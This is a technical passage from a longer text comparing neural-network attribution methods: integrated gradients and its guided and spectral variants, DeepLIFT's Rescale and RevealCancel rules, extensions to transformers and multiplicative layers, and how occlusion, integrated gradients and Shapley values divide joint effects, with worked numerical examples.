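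Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. One can then rescale every feature so that its baseline is 0 and its actual value is 1. Symmetry then requires the features to stay equal along the whole path, which makes the path straight, and it remains straight when the rescaling is undone. The online article *Interpretability* sketches a related argument for a network's internal activations, in which requiring consistency under changes of coordinates selects the straight line.

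Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four results of this kind:

| Candidates | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, insensitivity to unused inputs, symmetric monotonicity |
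| All attribution methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | A rule for products of powers, and continuity |

Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input scores in proportion to its value. Symmetric monotonicity means that if the output responds at least as strongly to one feature as to another everywhere between baseline and input, the first must score at least as much per unit of change. The rule for products divides each product among its features according to their exponents. Continuity then extends this rule to other smooth functions, because sums of such products can approximate them.

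These results are sound, but whether they are a reason to prefer integrated gradients depends on how desirable the axioms are. The case for affine scale invariance is strong when the features are temperatures and incomes, because an explanation should not change with the units of measurement. Proportionality suits investors dividing a profit, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) concede in the preprint of their paper that it seems less natural for machine learning. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists, because it is established that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

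The axioms also leave the user to choose the baseline and the output to explain. They don't restrict the path to inputs on which the network behaves sensibly, and this matters a great deal for images.

### Why the maps look noisy

On deep image networks, integrated gradients often scatters scores over parts of the image unrelated to the predicted class. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced one source of this noise to the path from the baseline.

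At each point along the line from a black image to the photograph, they compared the rate at which the output was changing along the line with the overall size of the gradient across all pixels. The overall size was about ten times larger. In one example, the output had almost stopped changing after the first 30 per cent of the path, but the gradients remained large for the rest of it. This matches the saturation that Sundararajan and colleagues saw in GoogLeNet.

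These observations are compatible because the output's rate of change is a sum over pixels, in which thousands of large positive and negative terms can cancel, whereas each pixel's score depends only on its own term. If that term varied randomly from one point of the path to the next, its average would shrink towards zero. However, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points of the path tend to resemble one another, so the terms accumulate. Pixels that contribute nothing to the prediction can therefore end up with sizeable scores. Completeness does not prevent this because it constrains only the total.

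The stretch where the output does change often lies near the black end of the path, where the images are so dark that they hardly resemble the photograph. The gradients there describe how the network begins to recognise a very dim picture, yet the average gives them the same weight as gradients close to the actual input.

Using too few steps can add to the noise, but using more will not remove the noise in the integral itself. The scattered scores are correct in the sense that they match the formula for that network and baseline. One can see them as an accurate record of an erratic function or as a side effect of integrating along a straight line. Researchers who take the second view have looked for better paths.

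### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues make the path depend on the network. At each step, their method computes the gradient for every pixel that has not yet reached its final value and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients. A pixel accumulates attribution while it moves, which is mostly when the output is insensitive to it. The aim is to minimize the sum of the absolute contributions along the path. Since completeness fixes the signed sum, this mainly removes contributions that would have cancelled.

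Such a path can stray far from the straight line. To limit this, the user can force it to meet the line at a chosen number of anchor points. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 as a reasonable default.

They evaluated the maps against regions that people had marked in the images. The table shows the probability that a pixel inside the marked region scores higher than a pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance level. The ImageNet column is for an Inception network, and the retina images come from screening for diabetic eye disease.

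| | ImageNet | Open Images | Retina images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

With 20 anchors, the guided path beats the straight line in all three columns. Without anchors, it does much worse than the straight line on the retina images, and worse even than the edge detector. The edge detector doesn't use the network at all, yet on Open Images it outperforms integrated gradients just by following outlines. Agreement with marked objects is therefore only modest evidence that a map describes the network.

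The guided path does not satisfy linearity. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity, which is part of linearity, for further study, but a small example shows that it fails. Let f = x1 · x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two gradients are equal along the whole path, so the features move together and each scores 0.5. Adding 10 · x1 to the output raises the gradient for x1 to at least 10, so x2 moves first. It reaches 1 while x1 is still 0, so x2 scores 0 and x1 scores 11. Linearity would require 10.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, because the added term depends only on x1.

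Guided integrated gradients also lacks affine scale invariance, because changing the units changes the sizes of the gradients and therefore the order in which features move. It still satisfies completeness, insensitivity to unused inputs and implementation invariance. The preprint of *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) also contains a proof of symmetry, which works because swappable features with equal values have equal gradients and so move together. On the small network, the gradients for x1 and x2 always have the same size, so the guided path is the straight line and the scores are again 1.5 and −0.5. The steps for one image cannot be computed in parallel, because each step depends on the gradients at the step before it.

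### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, choose the path from the image alone. They argue that the straight-line path produces noise because it introduces coarse shapes and fine texture at the same rate, and deep networks react erratically to small, fine-grained disturbances. Their method applies singular value decomposition, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, to the difference between the input and the baseline. In natural photographs, the largest patterns usually carry the broad structure, and the smallest carry texture and noise. The path introduces the large patterns first and the small ones later, with some overlap.

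They measured how quickly the network's confidence rose as they revealed pixels in order of score, and how quickly it fell as they deleted pixels in the same order. The table gives the difference between the two results on ImageNet, and a higher difference is better. Blur Integrated Gradients, an earlier method, uses a path along which a blurred photograph gradually sharpens.

| | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
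|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The ranking is less clear on other data. On photographs of pets with ResNet18, the blur path scored 0.546 and the spectral path 0.521, while the guided path, at 0.363, scored slightly below the straight line's 0.379. The spectral path took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for the straight line. In a pilot study on text, the spectral path approached the straight line's results only when the patterns overlapped so much that the two paths were nearly the same. That fits the explanation, since text has no obvious counterpart to coarse shapes and fine texture. Kim and colleagues say that their criterion justifies how the path is constructed but does not guarantee that the scores are faithful to the network.

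They are less careful in claiming that the method satisfies all the axioms that integrated gradients does. It does satisfy completeness, and it satisfies linearity because the path does not depend on the network. But their proof of symmetry covers rearrangements of the whole picture, such as rotations and reflections, whereas the original axiom covers swapping any two features.

A two-by-two-pixel image shows the difference. Let the brightnesses be 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, with a black baseline. With the overlap that Kim and colleagues use, the top-left pixel rises to 1.16 before falling to 1. The bottom-right pixel, which is black in both the baseline and the input, rises to 0.41 and then returns to 0. The path is therefore not monotone, and non-decreasing positivity no longer holds.

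Suppose the output is the product of the two top pixels. Swapping them doesn't change the output, and both have a brightness of 1, so symmetry requires a score of 0.5 for each. On the spectral path, the left pixel scores about 0.28 and the right one about 0.72.

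## DeepLIFT: passing differences from the baseline back through the layers

DeepLIFT runs the network just twice, once on the baseline and once on the input, while integrated gradients evaluates the gradient at many points between them. DeepLIFT divides the difference between the two outputs among the units of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on back to the input features. The scores satisfy completeness on ordinary feedforward networks, but two networks that compute the same function can get different scores if they are built differently.

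### The algorithm

The calculation that Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017 has five steps:

1. Run the network on the baseline and record the value of every unit.
2. Run the network on the input and record the values again.
3. For each unit t, subtract the baseline value t⁰ from the actual value, which gives the difference Δt = t − t⁰.
4. Work backwards from the output and compute a multiplier for every unit.
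5. Multiply each input feature's difference by its multiplier to get its attribution.

The multiplier takes the place of the gradient in ordinary backpropagation. If C(x, t) is the part of Δt that the method assigns to Δx, the multiplier is

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

A gradient is the same kind of ratio for a very small change in x, whereas a multiplier covers the whole change from the baseline to the actual value. Multipliers combine across layers as gradients do. If the features xi feed into units yj, which in turn feed into t, then

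m(xi, t) = Σj m(xi, yj) · m(yj, t)

With this chain rule, completeness at each unit is enough to guarantee completeness for the whole network. Each backward step replaces a unit's share of the output difference with shares for its inputs that have the same total, so the features' shares add up to the full output difference.

The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the user can keep the baseline values for the next input.

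### The Linear and Rescale rules

The algorithm still needs rules for the multipliers of single units. A linear unit computes y = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it drops out of the difference:

Δy = w1·Δx1 + … + wn·Δxn

The Linear rule gives each input its own term in this sum, so the multiplier of xi is its weight, wi. DeepLIFT therefore never attributes anything to a bias, unlike gradient × input.

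A nonlinear unit such as a ReLU has a single input z. All of Δy must then come from Δz, and the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to

m(z, y) = Δy / Δz

If Δz is close to zero, the software uses the ordinary derivative instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. For the unit ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1 with a baseline of 0, the multiplier is 0.1/10.1. The score is therefore 0.1, which equals the output, whereas gradient × input gave 10.1.

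On the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the two runs give these values:

| Unit | Baseline | Input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| f = ReLU(z) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The outer ReLU turns a difference of 2 into a difference of 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The two inner ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, so their multipliers are 1, and the weights between the layers are 1 and −1. Multiplying these along each path gives a multiplier of 1/2 for x1 and −1/2 for x2. The scores are 3 · 1/2 = 1.5 and 1 · (−1/2) = −0.5, the same as for integrated gradients.

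Layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method, passes back the output itself instead of its difference from a baseline. It divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs in proportion to their weighted values. Ancona and colleagues prove that the method's basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale applies one multiplier to everything that enters a unit, which can hide inputs that cancel each other. For example, the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) outputs 0 at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 2), so the multiplier is 0 and both inputs score 0. But changing x1 alone would have raised the output to 1, and the change in x2 cancelled that increase.

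RevealCancel treats the two directions separately. It splits Δz into Δz⁺, the sum of the terms that push z up, and Δz⁻, the sum of those that push it down. With σ for the nonlinear function, it then sets

Δy⁺ = ½ [σ(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − σ(z⁰)] + ½ [σ(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − σ(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [σ(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − σ(z⁰)] + ½ [σ(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − σ(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

The first line averages the effect of adding the positive terms before the negative terms and after them. The second line does the same for the negative terms. The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δz⁺ for inputs that raise z and Δy⁻/Δz⁻ for inputs that lower it.

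In the example, x1 raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.5. The score for x2 is likewise −0.5. These scores are Shapley values, with the positive sum and the negative sum as the players. DeepLIFT still divides each sum's score among its inputs in proportion to their terms.

Shrikumar and colleagues added the rule because Rescale credits only the smaller input in networks that compute min(x1, x2), although both inputs matter. To track positive and negative parts separately across layers, the method must also handle units whose parts cancel exactly, leaving a difference of zero. For these units, the Linear rule sends half of each part to the positive side of the next unit and half to the negative side.

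Rescale can be a better choice than RevealCancel when a unit responds only above a threshold and anything below the threshold is noise. Such a unit should pass nothing back when it is inactive. Rescale does this, but RevealCancel may pass back scores for noise that would have activated the unit on its own.

### Erasing digits and finding planted motifs

Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules in two experiments. The first used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and a network with two convolutional layers and 99.2 per cent test accuracy. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They scored every pixel for the original class and for the target class, subtracted the second score from the first, and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20 per cent of the image). They then measured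 how far the log-odds had moved from the original class towards the target, using 1,000 images of the original class.

In the MNIST experiment in "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences", DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds more than the other backpropagation methods tested, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which the paper suggests is because saturation and thresholds seldom cause trouble on MNIST. Integrated gradients also did equally well with 5 and 10 steps, so a coarse approximation probably does not explain why it did worse than DeepLIFT with RevealCancel.

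Erasing a pixel sets it to zero, which is both the background value of the images and the baseline for the scores, so the test and the scores use the same definition of removing a pixel. But the test erases many pixels together, so it favours a method that predicts the effect of removing a group rather than the effect of each pixel while the others remain.

The second experiment used simulated DNA, so the experimenters knew which parts of the sequence carried information. They generated random sequences of 200 bases and planted up to three copies each of two motifs, one bound by the protein GATA1 and the other by TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1 and detecting sequences with both.

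For each sequence, they took the five stretches that most resembled a motif and added up the scores in each stretch. A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 task and low ones for the GATA1 task. For the task that requires both, it should give high scores to both motifs, and higher ones when both are present. The methods failed in different ways:

- Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back, gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 task.
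- Gradient × input jumped abruptly once a stretch reached a certain resemblance to the motif, and could give weak matches undue importance. This is the threshold problem of ReLU(x − 10) in a trained network.
- Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less for the task that required both motifs.

RevealCancel removed this last error, but using it in every layer made the scores noisy. The cleanest results came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional units act as motif detectors, so that the input to an inactive unit is mostly noise.

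The simulation is the stronger of the two experiments because the planted motifs are the only systematic difference between the classes. The network should use these motifs, but a trained network may use something else. The task in which RevealCancel did best also resembles the min function that motivated the rule, since both motifs have to be present. Replacing Rescale with RevealCancel improved the results on the digits but added noise in some layers on DNA, so the best rule depends on the network and the data. A user without planted motifs to check against has little basis for choosing between the two rules.

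### When Rescale equals integrated gradients

On the small network, Rescale matched integrated gradients in a single backward pass. Writing Rescale as a gradient calculation helps explain when this happens. Ancona and colleagues show that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation, except that it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the average slope between the baseline and the actual value, Δy/Δz. The attribution is the feature's difference from the baseline multiplied by this modified gradient. A programmer can therefore implement Rescale by overriding only the derivatives of the nonlinear functions.

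Integrated gradients also averages slopes, but it averages the gradient of the whole network along the line from the baseline to the input. The two averages agree exactly for a network with one hidden nonlinear layer and a linear output:

f(x) = c + Σj vj · σ(zj), where zj = bj + Σi wji·xi

As x moves along the line at a constant speed, so does every zj, because zj is a linear function of x. The average of σ′(zj) along the line is then Δσ(zj)/Δzj, which is the Rescale multiplier. Both methods give

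Ai = Δxi · Σj vj · wji · Δσ(zj)/Δzj

More generally, the two methods agree if every route from a feature to the output passes through at most one nonlinear unit whose slope changes as x moves along the line. The gradient multiplies the slopes on each route, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages if only one factor varies. The small network has two nonlinear layers, but its inner ReLUs receive only positive values on the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so their slope is always 1. Only the slope of the outer ReLU changes, so the condition holds.

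It fails if an inner ReLU also switches on or off along the way. In the appendix to their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues compare f with a second network:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

This network subtracts the 1 inside the first ReLU instead of after it. The change makes a difference to the inner values only when x1 is below 1, and in that range both networks output 0. They therefore compute the same function. For g, the values along the line (3α, α) are

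| α | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Input of the outer ReLU | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Output g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The input of the outer ReLU first falls and then rises, and the unit is active for only half of the path. Rescale uses only the endpoints of the path, between which the unit's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The inner unit for x1 goes from 0 to 2 while its input, x1 − 1, goes from −1 to 2, which gives a multiplier of 2/3. The scores are 3 · 2/3 = 2 for x1 and −1 for x2. Integrated gradients still gives 1.5 and −0.5, because it depends only on the function.

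Sarpong and Commey give different conditions for agreement. They require a network of linear layers and monotone nonlinear functions, without skip connections, concatenation or attention, and conclude that the two methods agree as the difference between input and baseline approaches zero. The network g has such an architecture, but its scores still differ at the distances that users care about. Adding or concatenating values is linear, so it does not by itself make the methods disagree. In networks without multiplication, they can disagree only if at least two nonlinear units on the same route change slope along the line from baseline to input.

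### Two networks, one function

The pair f and g shows that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance:

| Method | Scores on f | Scores on g |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

RevealCancel happens to give the same scores for both networks, but it is not invariant either. If we replace ReLU(x2) in g with ReLU(2·x2) − ReLU(x2), which has the same value for every x2, RevealCancel's scores become 4/3 and −1/3.

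Sundararajan and colleagues say the problem arises because the chain rule holds for gradients but not in general for ratios of finite differences. The inequality they give to show this is actually an equality, because the intermediate difference cancels in a single chain of quantities. The chain rule can fail for these ratios only when units combine several inputs, as the outer ReLU does here.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives two reasons for requiring invariance. First, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and this definition does not mention how the network computes the output. Second, two sets of weights can compute the same function, and training may end at either one depending on where it started, so the explanation should not depend on which set training reached.

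The first reason is convincing when the question is about the function. A customer who asks why an insurance premium is high should not get a different answer because the insurer has rewritten its network without changing any premium. But the reason is circular when the question is how this network computes its answer, because f and g compute it differently. In g, the threshold of 1 applies to x1 alone, leaving x1 a contribution of 2. In f, the threshold applies after x2 has been subtracted, and the outer ReLU halves both contributions. The Rescale scores reflect this difference, which a method that depends only on the function cannot detect.

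The second reason matters less in practice than it seems to. In any ReLU network, one can swap the units of a layer, or double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the network's function or its DeepLIFT scores. Rewritings that do change the scores, such as the step from f to g, need a more specific arrangement of units, and these examples don't establish how often training produces such arrangements.

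DeepLIFT's input scores depend on the network's structure but don't by themselves explain it. A user who sees (2, −1) cannot tell where the threshold lies, and the scores also change when the network is rewritten in ways that nobody would regard as a different way of computing the answer. The contributions of the internal units, which DeepLIFT calculates anyway, are more informative about the mechanism than the totals for the inputs.

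### When units multiply

In the networks so far, units add up their inputs and then apply a function to the sum. If two units multiply their values, Rescale loses even completeness. Ancona and colleagues give the example

h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2)

Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), both factors and the output rise from 0 to 1. Backpropagation through a product multiplies the gradient for each factor by the value of the other, which is 1 here. The average slopes are 1/2 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second, so the modified gradient gives 2 · 1/2 · 1 = 1 to x1 and 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 to x2. The scores add up to 2 instead of 1 because each input gets credit for the whole output.

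The cause is a term that belongs to both factors. If y = a·b, then

Δy = b⁰·Δa + a⁰·Δb + Δa·Δb

and the modified gradient counts the last term twice. The first version of DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues described in their 2016 preprint, already had a remedy, which was to give half of the last term to each factor. The multipliers are then b⁰ + ½Δb for a and a⁰ + ½Δa for b. In the example, both inputs score 0.5, and the total is correct. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, so restoring completeness does not make the methods agree.

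The 2017 paper leaves out the rule for products and lists recurrent networks among its open problems. Many recurrent networks contain gates, units with values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it passes. When Ancona and colleagues applied the modified gradient to such networks, the scores differed from those of integrated gradients and were not meaningful.

### Attention

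Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply all the time. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token it can draw on. The weights come from a softmax over products of two other sets of vectors, the queries and keys:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = A·V

Q, K and V all depend on the input, so attention multiplies input-dependent values twice, once inside the softmax and once after it. The softmax is also difficult because each weight depends on the scores of all the tokens. Layer normalisation poses a similar difficulty because it divides each of a token's values by the standard deviation of them all. In an early attempt, *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), Arkhangelskaia and Dutta had to rewrite the backward pass by hand to apply DeepLIFT to BERT, a transformer that answers questions about a text.

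Most of the later work on rules for transformers extends layer-wise relevance propagation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two approaches. One treats the attention weights and the statistics of layer normalisation as constants and passes scores back only through the values. The other, AttnLRP, also passes scores back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Treating the weights as constants avoids having to divide credit between the weights and the values they multiply, but a word that affects the output only by directing attention to other words gets no credit.

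*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP, a version of the first approach, by checking how well each correlates with leave-one-out, which is occlusion of one token at a time. On BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, CP-LRP correlated better. Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers. Earlier work had favoured AttnLRP, but it used tests that insert or delete many features in order of their scores. The disagreement resembles the one between occlusion and integrated gradients, since one kind of test changes a single token and the other changes many. Agreement with leave-one-out is an advantage only for a user who wants to know the effect of removing one token.

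You et al. trace the weakness of the softmax rule partly to its use of a linear approximation. If the scores entering the softmax are all large and similar, the weights are nearly equal and their gradients are a poor guide to what would happen if a token were removed. Gradient × input has the same problem, but here it arises in one layer of a larger calculation.

### The order of multiplication

Dividing each product equally between its two factors also breaks implementation invariance. You et al. use the example x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The rule from the 2016 preprint divides products the same way when the baseline is zero.

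| Calculation | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, either order | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Occlusion, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

This difference is hard to defend as a fact about how the network works, because a programmer may choose the order for speed. It also arises in practice, since some transformers leave out the softmax, which means attention can be calculated as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). You et al. trained small networks of this kind on MNIST and found that the two orders led to different scores.

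In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) avoid the problem for products of three factors. They extend DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier that processes an image as four sequences and updates an internal state at each step. Each update includes a product of three quantities that all depend on the input. Their rule gives each factor its own term, half of every term it shares with one other factor, and a third of the term all three share. For the example above, this gives 8 to each input. They prove that the result equals both the Shapley value for the product and the average over the three ways of grouping the factors.

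For layer normalisation, Kakati and Puhan treat dividing by the standard deviation as multiplying by a factor shared by all of a token's values. They apply the half-and-half rule to this product and Rescale to the step that turns the variance into the factor. Other methods are less thorough. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for instance, has separate rules for the softmax and the attention product but passes scores through normalisation layers unchanged.

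The scores in MambaLIFT add up to the difference in the output, within rounding error. Kakati and Puhan call this completeness an accounting property, and found that the contributions of the network's internal mechanisms did not predict the effects of intervening on them. The Shapley result holds for each product alone, not for the network as a whole. In their tests, which have not yet been peer reviewed, MambaLIFT beat a version of layer-wise relevance propagation when they replaced deleted pixels with the mean colour, but had no clear advantage when they blurred the pixels instead.

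### What the software computes

The choice of rule often depends on what the software offers. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, compared six packages. Three of them, captum, deeplift and their own innsight, had the Rescale rule, and only deeplift and innsight had RevealCancel. So at that time, anyone who ran DeepLIFT in captum, a widely used PyTorch package, got Rescale, even though the 2017 paper reports its best results with RevealCancel in at least one layer.

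This gap exists because Captum modifies each layer's gradient during the ordinary backward pass. That works for rules such as Rescale, which need only the layer's own input and output. RevealCancel also requires separating the terms that raised the unit's input from those that lowered it, and that information comes from the previous layer.

New architectures create more work of this kind. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) points out that software for relevance propagation usually defines a rule for each type of layer, and people can keep inventing new types. It proposes rules for elementary operations, such as addition and multiplication, which software can combine to build the backward pass for any layer. This saves programmers from rewriting the same rules, but it also makes the scores depend on how a layer is broken down into operations, so the order of multiplication can change them.

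Packages that offer the same rule mostly give the same scores. When Koenen and Wright ran them on 1,600 small untrained networks, the Rescale scores rarely differed by more than a millionth, and the largest differences were about a thousandth. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small region of an image, is an exception. The largest value may be in different places for the input and the baseline, and Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to pass scores back in that case. The package shap, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, handles max pooling differently from captum and innsight, so its scores differ from theirs.

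## How the three methods share out joint effects

Occlusion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can disagree even when the model, the input and the baseline are all the same. For the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), they give these scores:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
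| DeepLIFT, either rule | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The disagreement concerns a part of the output that neither input produces alone. At the baseline, the output is 0. Switching only x1 to its actual value raises the output to 2, and switching only x2 leaves it at 0. If these effects simply added up, the output at (3, 1) would be 2, but it is 1. The difference of −1 is the joint effect of the two inputs. For any function of two inputs,

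joint effect = f(x1, x2) − f(x1, x′2) − f(x′1, x2) + f(x′1, x′2)

Occlusion and integrated gradients both give x1 the 2 that it adds alone, and x2 the 0. Occlusion then adds the full joint effect of −1 to each input's score, giving 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 − 1 = −1, while integrated gradients adds half to each. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also splits the joint effect equally here, but on g, the rewritten network that computes the same function, its scores of (2, −1) put the whole joint effect on x2.

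### Three small functions

Three functions with different kinds of joint effect are enough to show how the methods differ. For each function, the baseline is (0, 0) and the output rises from 0 to 1. The last column gives the Shapley value, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can switch from baseline to actual values.

| Function and input | Joint effect | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT, Rescale | DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | Shapley value |
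|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1) | −1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x1·x2 at (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | no rule | no rule | (0.5, 0.5) |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the first function, the inputs are redundant, like two smoke detectors that can each set off the same alarm. When both have detected smoke, disconnecting either one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. These scores correctly show that the alarm doesn't depend on either detector alone, but they don't mean that neither matters, because disconnecting both silences the alarm. Shrikumar and colleagues use this function to argue that perturbation methods can underestimate inputs whose effect has saturated.

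Integrated gradients instead splits the credit for the alarm equally between the two inputs. Along the line (α, α), the output rises until α reaches 1/2 and then stays at 1. Each gradient is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each input gets 0.5. Rescale gives the same scores because the input of the ReLU falls by 2 while its output falls by 1. Occlusion could also detect the effect by removing both inputs as one patch, but the user would have to know in advance which inputs to group.

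When both inputs to the product x1·x2 go from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. Resetting either input to 0 removes the whole increase, so occlusion gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2. Along the line (α, α), the gradient for each input equals the value of the other, which averages 1/2, so integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. DeepLIFT's 2017 rules do not cover products, but the half-and-half rule in the 2016 preprint also gives each input 0.5.

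The minimum is the most contentious case. Suppose a cook has one bun and three patties and makes as many burgers as possible, which is one. Removing either the bun or all the patties leaves no burger, so occlusion returns (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the bun, because buns are always scarcer than patties along the line (α, 3α) and the output depends only on the buns. That suits a cook who is deciding what to buy more of, but it is a poor way to split the price of the burger between the baker and the butcher. The Shapley value is better for that purpose. It averages what each ingredient adds over the two possible orders, and only the ingredient added second increases the number of burgers, so each gets 0.5.

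Shrikumar and colleagues, who designed RevealCancel partly for this case, prefer the even split. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the same two answers for the input (1, 3) and call the preference for either "somewhat subjective". Both answers are defensible when one input is much smaller than the other, but the Shapley value has an advantage when the inputs are almost equal. A tiny change in the inputs can then make integrated gradients move all the credit from one input to the other, as with the maximum, whereas the Shapley value hardly changes.

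The product at (1, 1) and the minimum at (1, 3) are both 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Occlusion and the Shapley value use only these outputs, so they give both functions the same attributions. Integrated gradients gives them different attributions because it also evaluates each function at points between absent and present. This helps when those points mean something, as a half-full stock of buns does, but the meaning of half a word is less clear.

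### Sharing a product by its exponents

A general rule covers products of powers of the form T = c·x1^a·x2^b, where c is a constant, a and b are positive whole numbers, and the baseline is (0, 0).

Under occlusion, setting either input to zero makes the whole term zero. Each input therefore gets T, and the scores add up to 2T.

For integrated gradients, the gradient with respect to x1 at the point (αx1, αx2) is

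c·a·(αx1)^(a−1)·(αx2)^b = a·α^(a+b−1)·T/x1

Multiplying by x1 and averaging over the path gives

A1 = a·T · ∫₀¹ α^(a+b−1) dα = a/(a+b) · T

By the same calculation, x2 gets b/(a+b) · T. The input with the higher exponent gets the larger share.

The Shapley value averages what x1 adds over the two orders in which the inputs can change. Changing x1 first adds nothing, because x2 is still zero, and changing it second adds T, so x1 gets T/2 whatever the exponents are.

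Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, state the same rules for any number of inputs. They divide the term x1²·x2·x3² as follows:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | T | T | T | 3T |
| Integrated gradients | 2/5 T | 1/5 T | 2/5 T | T |
| Shapley value | 1/3 T | 1/3 T | 1/3 T | T |

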